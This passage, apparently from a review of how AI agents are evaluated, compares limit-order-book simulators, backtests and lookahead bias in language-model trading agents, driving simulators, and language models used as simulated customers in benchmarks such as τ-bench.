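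The classical models had the opposite fault. The constant-rate model, its variant and the Hawkes process showed no measurable impact law on any share. The queue-reactive model had a measurable exponent on four of the five shares, but its impact on AMD was less than a fifth of the real size. A broker who tested an order-splitting program in one of these models might conclude that large orders cost almost nothing to execute.

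This is surprising, because other researchers have found clear impact in similar models. Ravagnani and Lillo (2025), in *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model*, measured impact in a constant-rate model fitted to Tesla shares. Each order permanently moved the price by about five ticks, so 100 orders moved it by about 500. They then made sell limit orders more likely after price rises and buy limit orders more likely after falls. With this change, the price rose more slowly as the metaorder went on and partly reversed afterwards. The same variant showed no law in the benchmark.

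Ravagnani and Lillo studied a share with a wide spread and few orders at each price. Each order they inserted was as large as a typical order in the model, so it often used up all the orders at the best price. Nigmatulin and colleagues instead inserted small orders far apart in time, and used default settings for the price reaction rather than fitting it to each share. A developer should therefore test a simulator with orders like those the agent will send.

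*Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* also reported better results than the benchmark found, with an exponent of 0.55 and a price that settled about ten minutes after the buying stopped. The paper tested a program that traded as much in five minutes as the whole market normally does. Nigmatulin and colleagues object that this experiment, which used ten orders, did not separate the model's reaction from the effect of the matching rules.

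### Explanations and limits

Nigmatulin and colleagues think the neural networks are too slow to replace waiting orders after trades use them up. In a real market, part of each order's effect on the price fades before the next order arrives, which limits the total effect. They suspect that the networks' memories are too short. To bring the price back, a network would need some record of the price before the metaorder began, but three of the networks took in only 500 messages at a time and the other two 4,000, while the AMD metaorder lasted about 40,000. The two networks with longer memories did no better than the others, but even they could take in only about a tenth of the metaorder at once, so the comparison doesn't settle whether short memory is the cause.

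The benchmark also compared these results with LOB-Bench scores, which measure how realistic a model's output is in isolation. The ranking by these scores and the ranking by how close the exponents were to 0.5 had a correlation of 0.54 for Alphabet but −0.71 for Microsoft. The model that best imitates the data can therefore have one of the least realistic reactions, so developers need to measure both.

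Nigmatulin and colleagues added artificial price effects with known exponents to recorded data, and their method recovered the exponents with a small downward error of at most 0.11. In 500 trials with no effect to find, the method never reported one. No model in the benchmark passed the test for the square-root law, including the replay with a fading price effect, so without these checks a reader might suspect that the test was impossible to pass.

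The results cover only one month on one exchange, with small market orders at a fixed share of trading. They do not cover waiting orders, which made the earlier world agent easy to exploit. That simulator had also produced a realistic impact curve for market orders, so passing a test like this one would not guarantee realistic reactions to other strategies. The square-root law is also an imperfect target, because it comes from records of traders who chose when to trade, and news they had anticipated may have caused part of the measured price change.

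### Counterfactuals without an order

With some generators, users can explore a different kind of "what if" question, namely how the order book might look if the future market were in a different state. *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) introduced a neural network that generates order books for a market state the user chooses. The user can ask for a rising price, high volatility, many waiting orders or an imbalance between buyers and sellers. Wang and Ventre call the results counterfactual because they show the order book under these alternative conditions.

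During training, the program calculates these properties from the same 32 seconds of data that the network is learning to generate. The network therefore learns what order books look like when, for example, the price is rising, but not what made it rise. In the two-worlds example, a user who asked for minutes with a rising price would get buy orders 80% of the time in both worlds. That output would be correct, but it would not show whether the agent's own purchase raises the price.

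Wang and Ventre tested *DiffLOB* by asking it for extreme market conditions, such as high volatility, and comparing its output with real periods in the top or bottom 20% for that property. This checks whether the generated market resembles real markets in that state. For Amazon shares, *DiffLOB* did better than an older kind of generator at high volatility, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.06 compared with 0.09 (lower is better). It did much worse for rising prices, at 0.52 compared with 0.04.

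A generator like this can still be useful for testing. Adding its output to the training data of a program that predicted the direction of Amazon's share price changed the program's accuracy from 6% to 29% in the periods with the steepest falls, and from 98% to 94% in those with the steepest rises. A developer could also use it to see how an agent behaves in a falling market, as long as the agent trades too little to affect the price. To measure the cost of a large order, the developer needs a simulator that responds to that order.

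### Agent-based simulators and the same test

None of the 13 models in the LOB-Impact benchmark was an agent-based simulator. Two of the classical models descend from "zero-intelligence" models, but neither contains separate traders. The benchmark therefore can't show whether agent-based simulators react better than models fitted to data.

The nearest thing to a comparable test comes from a team at the simulation company Simudyne and the Hong Kong exchange. *Agent-based Liquidity Risk Modelling for Financial Markets* (Vytelingum, Baggott and colleagues, 2025) calibrates simulated traders to data on Hang Seng index futures. Some of these traders treat every trade as a sign that somebody may have information about what the futures are worth, and adjust their own estimate. Byrd's zero-intelligence traders make no such inference. Vytelingum and colleagues report that their simulated market follows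 the square-root law, and that part of the price change fades after a metaorder while the rest is permanent. They say they did not write these effects into the model directly.

This is encouraging, but the developers tested their own simulator and had designed the traders' inferences to produce realistic impact. They also reviewed two earlier impact tests in ABIDES, including the one by Balch and colleagues, and found no clear sign of the square-root law in either. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) likewise claims that its simulated market behaves realistically and is suitable for testing strategies. It finds that the market can react very differently to the same strategy depending on whether the market is trading continuously, has collapsed or is frozen. If so, a single impact test under ordinary conditions would not be enough.

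Coletta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that agent-based models were not yet a viable way to test strategies realistically, because data on individual traders are scarce and calibration is difficult. This was a judgement about how hard such models are to build, as they had not run one through their own tests to measure how it reacts.

That measurement is now possible because the LOB-Impact software is public and accepts any simulator that produces individual order messages. The blind control, which hides the agent's orders, is simple to build for a neural network but harder for simulated traders. If a trader sells 40 shares to the agent, the simulator must still deduct them from the trader's holdings. The developers would then have to decide whether the trader's later orders count as a reaction to the agent or as part of the market's mechanics.

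## Whether results on recorded data hold in live use

Recorded data shows little about how others would react to a new agent, but its supporters can still prefer it for agents too small to provoke a reaction. If an agent buys 40 shares of a heavily traded company, the recorded prices are close to what it would have paid that day, and they come from real people's trades. Researchers can check how reliable recorded data is for such agents by comparing an agent's results on a recording with its later results in live use.

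### Backtests of 888 trading programs

Quantopian ran a website where anybody could write a trading program and backtest it on historical share prices. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with each program's performance on at least six months of later data.

The usual measure of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. If a program earns 12% a year, cash earns 2% and the standard deviation is 10%, the ratio is 1. Among the 888 programs, the Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (a correlation below 0.16), so an investor could hardly have used it to pick the programs that would do well.

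Other features of the backtest were more useful, such as how much a program's value varied and how far it fell from its peak. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained about 17% of the variation. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests an author had run, the further their program tended to fall short of its backtested results.

The later results were also simulated, on prices recorded after the authors had written their programs, so market impact cannot explain the shortfall. The backtests failed to predict results even on more recorded data, which is easier than predicting live results.

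### One history and many attempts

Jain and colleagues warn that a strategy fitted to a share's single price history may do badly on new data. A developer who tries many versions of a program will find some that did well by luck. Suppose that no version has any real advantage, so every true Sharpe ratio is zero. The measured ratio still varies, with a standard deviation of about 1 over one year of data and about 0.45 over five years. If the versions' results are independent, the best one will on average have these ratios:

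| Versions tried | Best ratio, one year of data | Best ratio, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

A developer can expect to find a ratio of 1 over five years, which looks respectable, among fewer than 100 worthless versions. Versions of the same program usually resemble each other, so in practice it takes more of them to reach a given ratio by luck than the table shows, but a computer can try millions. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high simulated performance is easy to achieve after relatively few attempts, and criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many they made.

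Holding back part of the recorded data helps only if the developer rarely tests on it. If they test 100 versions on the held-back year and keep the best, they have used that year to choose the version, so the table applies to that year's results as well.

Simulators of either kind can help avoid overfitting to one history, because they can generate thousands of histories and a program that was lucky in one will do badly in most of the others. But the program can then overfit to the simulator. The strategies that exploited the world agent of Coletta and colleagues relied on faults present in every history it generated, so more simulated data would not have exposed them. Jain and colleagues suggest mixing real and simulated data in training, or keeping some real data for a final test.

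### Language models that remember the recording

The language model behind an agent may have been trained on text about the recorded period. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% the day after it announced a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model trained on text about the jump can "predict" it from the original headline. The paper tested Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ended in December 2023. Its measure of this bias stayed positive until then and fell almost to zero in the following year.

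Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero.

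Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, measured how a model's knowledge of the test period might affect a backtest. They ran five published trading agents, all using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They tested the agents on one period in 2021 and one in 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.79% and 13.35%). In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their returns were 50% to 72% lower.

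The comparison has only one period on each side, so it can't separate the effect of the model's memory from ordinary overfitting by the agents' designers or from other differences between 2021 and 2024. In a more direct test of memory, Li and colleagues altered the agents' information about ten shares, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with a random series. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. Keeping some of them may have been right, but an agent that was analysing its inputs should have changed more of them when the prices became random.

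Models don't always make a profit when their training data covers the test period. Wang ran six models through 2020, 2022 and most of 2026, in 91 runs, and calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the agent earned from its exposure to the market and to broad types of share. No run had a statistically significant alpha, although all six models' training data ended after 2022. But Wang had hidden the companies' names and the dates in about half of the leaderboard runs.

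### How a date can give the answer away

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested whether a date alone is enough to trigger a model's knowledge of what came next. The test uses 258 monthly summaries of economic data, each containing only figures that were public at the time. The model reads a summary and makes eight forecasts, once with the date and once without it. Jia then compares crisis months, such as those in late 2008, with calm ones:

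gap = (share of pessimistic forecasts in crisis months) − (share in calm months)

date effect = gap with the date − gap without the date

In an invented example, when a model sees the dates, 80% of its forecasts for crisis periods and 30% of its forecasts for calm periods are pessimistic, a gap of 50 points. Without the dates, the figures are 55% and 35%, a gap of 20 points. The economic data are the same in both cases, so seeing the dates added 30 points to the gap.

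The effect was significant in all six 2026 models that Jia tested, in four of the five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 where the test could measure it. Jia also shifted the dates on real data by 66 months. The same 2026 models became more pessimistic when the false date fell in a crisis, whatever the data showed.

Simulators that use historical data can leak information in the same way. The ABIDES experiment with IBM shares used recorded trades from September 30, 2008. A language-model agent that knew the date could sell everything at the start, and its developer might mistake this prior knowledge for good judgement.

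Developers have several ways to limit the leak, each with a cost:

- **Hide names and dates.** Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey, cite research in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues.
- **Test only on data from after the model's training.** This removes the leak but leaves a short recording. Developers also need to know when the model's knowledge ends, and Jia found that it ended up to eight months before the date the vendor gave. For a developer who waits until the vendor's date, the error is harmless, but it wastes months of usable data.
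- **Train a model only on old text.** *DatedGPT* (2026) does this separately for each cutoff year, with about 100 billion tokens of text each time. The result is a different model from the one the developer wants to deploy.

Dated models are still useful for estimating how much of a backtest's result is genuine. Ren and colleagues report that one such model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 in a trading test, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. Leakage accounts for 38% to 46% of the unrestricted models' ratios if those models were no better at reading the news, and for less if they were better.

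A recording can also leak future information that the model has not memorized. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so a model can use a headline from 4.05 p.m. to trade at the 4 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date. When it could trade only at the first opening price after each headline appeared, it lost 0.067% per trade.

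### From recorded prices to real money

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 trading programs on 2025 data for ten large cryptocurrencies. From June to September 2026, they ran 14 of these in paper trading, where a program trades pretend money on an exchange's practice system as prices arrive. For the last four weeks, they also gave four programs real money to trade.

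The 2025 backtests predicted paper-trading returns poorly. Eight of the 14 programs used machine learning to predict prices, and their median return fell from 36.0% in the backtest to −9.8% in paper trading. The median for the other six, which used reinforcement learning or language models, rose from −29.9% to 13.2%. Part of this reversal was predictable because Yu and colleagues had picked the eight from 24 similar programs for their good backtests, so some had probably been lucky. Market conditions also differed, as Bitcoin lost 7.63% in 2025 but gained 30.35% during the paper trading.

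Yu and colleagues then backtested the 14 programs over the same dates as the paper trading. The eight machine-learning programs had a median return of about −17%, so the backtest now showed that most of them would do badly. Across all 14 programs, the backtest and paper-trading returns differed by 6.25 percentage points on average, and ten programs did better in paper trading. The earlier failure therefore came mostly from the change of period, and much less from the way a backtest fills orders.

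The table shows the returns of the four programs that traded real money, with all three methods covering the same four weeks.

| Program | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (language model) | 6.18% | 10.10% | 3.72% |
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| Holding Bitcoin | 11.63% | 11.63% | 11.63% |

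The backtest ranked the four programs in the same order as real trading did, and it correctly showed that all of them would do worse than holding Bitcoin. Its returns differed from the real ones by about 3.2 points on average, compared with about 2.9 for paper trading. Four programs over four weeks are a small sample, but the result suggests that a backtest can be fairly accurate about a period when it uses prices from that period. Developers never have those prices before deployment, so this is only limited support for testing on recorded data.

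A program's trades missed their intended price by about six times as much with real money as in paper trading. Paper trading used live market prices, but it evidently filled orders at better prices than real orders would get.

Live tests also have weaknesses, because trading days cannot be rerun to check whether a model that made money was lucky. Ren and colleagues describe a live test called DeepFund in which one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the US market fell 6.9%. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

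Wang's figures also show how long a convincing live test would take. With about a year of daily returns, the standard error of a run's alpha was typically 7.2 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the time, so it would take (2 × 7.2 / 3)², or about 23 years, to show at two standard errors that an agent beats the market by 3 points a year. A developer who can't wait that long has to rely partly on recorded or simulated markets. Trading costs are much quicker to measure than profits, because every trade gives a new observation.

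### Learning from an earlier agent's decisions

Most recorded market data describe other people's trades, but a firm that has already deployed an agent also has a log of that agent's decisions and what happened after each one. This log is better because it includes real traders' reactions to those decisions. The firm can use it to estimate how a new agent would have done, provided that the old agent chose partly at random and the log includes the probability of each choice.

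The standard method is importance weighting. It gives more weight to records in which the old agent did what the new one would be likely to do:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ

wᵢ = product over all steps of (new agent's probability of the logged action / old agent's probability of it)

Here *n* is the number of records, and Rᵢ is the result of record *i*, such as the cost of a purchase.

Suppose the old agent made 1,000 purchases, each time either placing a limit order and waiting, with probability 0.8, or buying immediately, with probability 0.2. The 800 purchases where it waited cost an average of 1.0 cent per share, because the price sometimes rose before the order filled, and the 200 immediate purchases cost an average of 0.6 cents. The new agent would wait with probability 0.4. Each record of waiting therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each immediate purchase gets 0.6/0.2, or 3.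 The new agent's estimated cost is (800 × 0.5 × 1.0 + 200 × 3 × 0.6)/1,000, or 0.76 cents per share, compared with 0.92 cents for the old agent.

This method doesn't use a simulator, so nobody has to guess how other traders behave. But it needs far more data when an agent makes a series of decisions. Suppose the new agent always takes one particular action at each of ten steps, and the old agent chose that action half the time. The chance that a record matches at all ten steps is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Out of 100,000 records, about 98 would match and get a weight of 1,024 each, and the rest would get a weight of zero. With 20 steps, only about one record in a million would match.

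The method works better for small changes. If the old agent chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses one of them with probability 0.55, no ten-step record has a weight above 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. So a firm can improve an agent gradually from its own logs, but it can't use them to evaluate one that behaves very differently. The Lucas critique also applies. Other traders might learn to expect an agent that always bought immediately, and the log of an agent that did so a fifth of the time would not show the effect.

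### Replayed and reactive traffic

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) scored each self-driving program in three ways on the same recordings. They used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. In the simplest test, the program predicts the path the human driver took over the next eight seconds. In the other two, the program controls the car for 15 seconds while the surrounding cars either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a written rule for keeping a safe distance. All scores run from 0 to 100.

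| Driving program | Predicting the human's path | Driving in replayed traffic | Driving in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (written rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| The human's recorded drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

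Accuracy on recorded data was a misleading guide to how well a program drove. PDM-Open predicted the human's path best, although it ignored all other road users and used only its own recent motion and the middle of its lane. When it drove, small errors accumulated until it left the road. The rule-based programs often chose a different path from the human's, which lowered their prediction scores, but they stayed on the road.

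The programs ranked almost the same whether or not the other cars reacted, with only the bottom two changing places. But the score for the human's recorded drive fell from 94 to 80 when the other cars reacted. The human had driven among the real cars, and the recording could not adjust to simulated cars that behaved differently. A test environment can therefore give a poor score to driving that was good in the original traffic.

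Dauner and colleagues report that the replayed cars seem too aggressive and the rule-following cars too passive. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the simulator, cites earlier work in which the vast majority of failures in simulated driving happened because other vehicles could not react to the car under test and, for example, drove into it.

Peng and colleagues later replaced the rule-following cars nearest to the tested car with ones that had learned from recordings. On a set of difficult scenes, this changed which program came out ahead:

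| Driving program | Rule-following traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| The human's recorded drive | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM-Closed stayed ahead of both learned programs on ordinary scenes. In difficult situations, though, a developer's choice of program could depend on who built the simulated traffic.

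Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic the fairer test, and its cars did resemble recorded ones more closely. The higher score for the human's drive is only weak evidence that these cars react realistically, because cars that repeat what the real cars did will always suit the human's recorded path, and pure replay suits it best of all. The learned traffic also uses the same type of neural network as Diffusion-Planner, which may have given that program an advantage. Neither team compared the simulated scores with how the programs drive on real roads, so their results can't show which traffic better predicts real driving.

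### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The self-driving company Waymo runs a public competition for simulating traffic. According to *ECoSim* (2026), entrants start from a real scene and simulate 32 possible futures, each with up to 128 road users and lasting eight seconds. The score depends on how likely the road users' actual behavior is under those futures, based on features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and leaving the road. Collisions carry extra weight, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

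Suppose a real car was travelling at 8 to 9 metres per second after three seconds, and its speed is in that range in eight of the 32 simulated futures. The simulator has assigned the real speed a probability of about 0.25. The challenge combines many such figures into a score between 0 and 1. Even an excellent simulator would score below 1, because it can't predict which of several reasonable things a driver will do.

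*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that, under the 2025 rules, traffic that continues at constant speed scored 0.3985 and the neural network SMART-R1 scored 0.7855. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, gives 0.7852 for a rival model, TrajTok, so the leading models now score almost the same. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with written rules, scored 0.653 under the slightly different 2024 rules.

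Entrants simulate every road user, including the car that made the recording, so the challenge measures only realism. A high score doesn't guarantee safe driving. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their self-play drivers with a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play drivers, but it collided more often and reached its destination less often.

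Developers have also begun to train simulators on the realism score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning. This raises the score but makes it weaker evidence of realism, just as reproducing a pattern is weaker evidence when developers built that pattern into the simulator.

### What regulators accept

UN guidelines for validating automated driving treat simulation as one source of evidence. Manufacturers also have to test on tracks and public roads, pass an audit of their safety processes and monitor their cars after release. If they rely on a simulation, they have to show it is credible. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test. The EU included a similar assessment in its 2022 rules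 for approving fully automated vehicles.

A manufacturer compares the simulation with physical tests to show that it is accurate. For example, a driver on a test track could cut in front of the automated car at a set speed and distance, and engineers could check whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment and as hard. This gives good evidence about the simulated vehicle and its sensors but weaker evidence about the simulated drivers around it, because the driver on the track follows instructions instead of reacting to the automated car as someone on a public road would.

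## Language models as simulated people

A developer can write a momentum trader's rule in one line of code, but no short rule covers how a simulated customer should answer an unexpected question. Language models can generate such answers. Researchers now use these models to play the participants in agent-based models, and developers use them to play customers when testing conversational agents.

The dispute about simulated traders recurs in both settings. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but its developers did not fit it to data on the particular customers or traders it has to imitate.

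### From written rules to prompts

Researchers call an agent-based model "generative" when language models control its participants. Each participant has a persona (a description of who it is) and often a store of memories. At each step, the program prompts the language model with the persona, the relevant memories and the current situation to get the participant's next action. It then carries out that action and updates the simulated world. In the earlier market example, a developer could replace the value trader's formula with a description of a cautious fund manager who thinks the share is worth $9.98, then give the language model the order book and prompt it for an order.

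Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) traces the surge of interest in simulating people with language models to a 2023 paper whose language-model characters lived in a small world resembling the video game *The Sims*. Larooij and Törnberg explain that language models appeal to modellers because agent-based models have long been criticised for reducing people to simple rule-followers with no emotions, stories or social norms. A language model can remember, argue and hold a conversation without a separate rule for each. Critics had also complained that agent-based models reflected the modeller's assumptions more than real behaviour, and Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the new models to see whether they also solved this problem.

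### The validation record

The review covers 35 papers found in a March 2025 search. In 22 of them, the main validation was subjective, and in 15 of those, all of it was. For example, researchers asked people whether the characters' behaviour was believable, or argued that the simulation resembled a familiar social pattern. Fourteen papers relied on the judgement of experts, paid online workers or other language models.

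Many of the papers that used data compared the wording of simulated posts with real ones, even though researchers usually simulate a social media platform to find out what a change to it would do. Larooij and Törnberg argue that wording hardly matters for this purpose, and that researchers should check when and how users react to one another. One team that compared reactions found that its simulated Reddit users followed other people's likes and dislikes more strongly than real users do.

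Language models are also harder to inspect than written rules because their answers depend on billions of parameters. The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers need many runs to know what is typical. Most of the papers relied on one run, and none did the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary. They also warn that language models may exaggerate stereotypes, invent memories or reproduce past events from their training data, as the trading agents did with 2022.

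Given the review's counts, a developer can't assume that a published generative model reacts as people would. The counts cover only what researchers in a young field had done by early 2025, however, and don't show that validation is impossible.

### The same persona in three formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much small choices in a prompt can matter. Their first experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets nothing.

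Ye and colleagues told each model that it was a strategic player who wanted as many points as possible. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, keeping the meaning the same, and ran 30 ten-round games in each condition. Changing the format alone moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by one point. Researchers who each tested one format on one model could have drawn almost opposite conclusions about how strategic players behave.

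Written rules also have arbitrary settings, but a developer who changes one knows that the rule has changed. Few developers would expect bullet points in a prompt to change a simulated trader's strategy.

Ye and colleagues want researchers to check a simulation more thoroughly when they make stronger claims from it. A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks, one used to explain why something happens needs more, and one used to guide policy needs the most. A simulation used to test an AI agent before deployment needs nearly as much checking as one that guides policy, because somebody will act on the result. If an agent seems to cause a crash in a market of language-model traders, its developer should rewrite the traders' personas, reorder their instructions and replace their language model, then see whether the crash still happens.

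Another precaution is to use language models for only part of a simulation. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated how AI companies, benchmark makers, funders and regulators respond to one another over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make the organisations' strategic plans, while written rules determine benchmark scores and the choices of 51 groups of consumers. The researchers can also replace the language models with written rules to run the simulation many more times. In their simulation, keeping benchmark questions private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

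### A customer who wants to return a water bottle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one shop task, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model is also told that she is in debt, sad and "very brief". If she can make only the return or the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.

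The agent under test can't see this instruction. It has the shop's policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders. A successful conversation goes like this:

1. The simulated customer asks for the return and the exchange.
2. The agent finds the order. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent explains that she has to choose.
3. The agent works out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tells her both figures.
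4. The simulated customer chooses the return, and the agent records it.
5. The simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the program checks the shop's database.

The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain both amounts. This check is fast and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues had to rewrite each instruction until only one outcome was possible. A real Mei Davis might lose patience, decide to keep the bottle or ask for a discount instead. The check also misses some mistakes, since an agent that broke the policy by returning the bottle without asking her to confirm would still pass.

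Unlike a recorded conversation, a simulated customer lets the developer run the same task repeatedly with different phrasing each time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, Yao and colleagues estimate its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row as C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or 21%.

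Later tests give the simulated customer more to do. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer also operates tools, as people do when a support agent talks them through fixing a phone. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and covers ten kinds of service.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with real people. The researchers recruited 451 participants in the United States to play the customer across all 165 tasks, with three different people attempting each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the customer.

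They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six things and averaged the scores. Four concern behaviour: the customer's style, how it gives information, how it asks for and expresses clarity, and how it reacts to errors. The other two measure whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The behaviour scores compare how common a habit is:

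score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

*M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the figure for people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The table shows the results for people compared with one another and for eight of the simulators. The overall score also includes the two parts not shown.

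| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 69.5 |
| CoSER-8B (fine-tuned) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
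| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 61.7 |
| HumanLike-7B (fine-tuned) | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 59.8 |
| HumanLM-opinion (fine-tuned) | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best score of all 31, almost 17 points below people. For example, in a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

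Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail in about 22 tasks out of 100, rather than the 36 or so it failed with real people.

A simulator can predict an agent's success rate well despite a low overall score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall, but when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with this simulator differed from its rate with people by an average of 8.1 percentage points. This was the smallest gap among the 31 simulators and as small as the gap between one batch of people and another. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap was 11.9 points. A developer estimating an agent's failure rate should give this gap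 more weight than differences in style, such as a simulated customer saying "please" too often.

The results of the automatic check in τ-bench also differed from the participants' judgments. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Correct refusals may explain some of the difference, because an agent that rightly turns down a request passes the check but leaves the customer without what they wanted.

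Better language models will not necessarily fix the behaviour. None of the 31 models in the study is among the newest now available, but the newer ones tested were not consistently better. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, while Google's fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also tried telling GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as they intended, but also too uncertain, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

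### Simulators trained on human conversations

The four fine-tuned simulators in the study, which developers had trained further to play users or sound human, all did worse than a general model of similar size that was given only a prompt. They scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 69.5. Supporters of fitted models might have expected training on human text to produce the better simulator. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

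This is evidence that not just any human data will do, but it doesn't count against grounding a simulator in the right data, because none of the four models had trained on people doing these tasks. CoSER-8B, for example, was trained on literature. Using these models to play airline customers is a little like fitting a market model to one exchange and using it for another. They also had trouble following detailed instructions.

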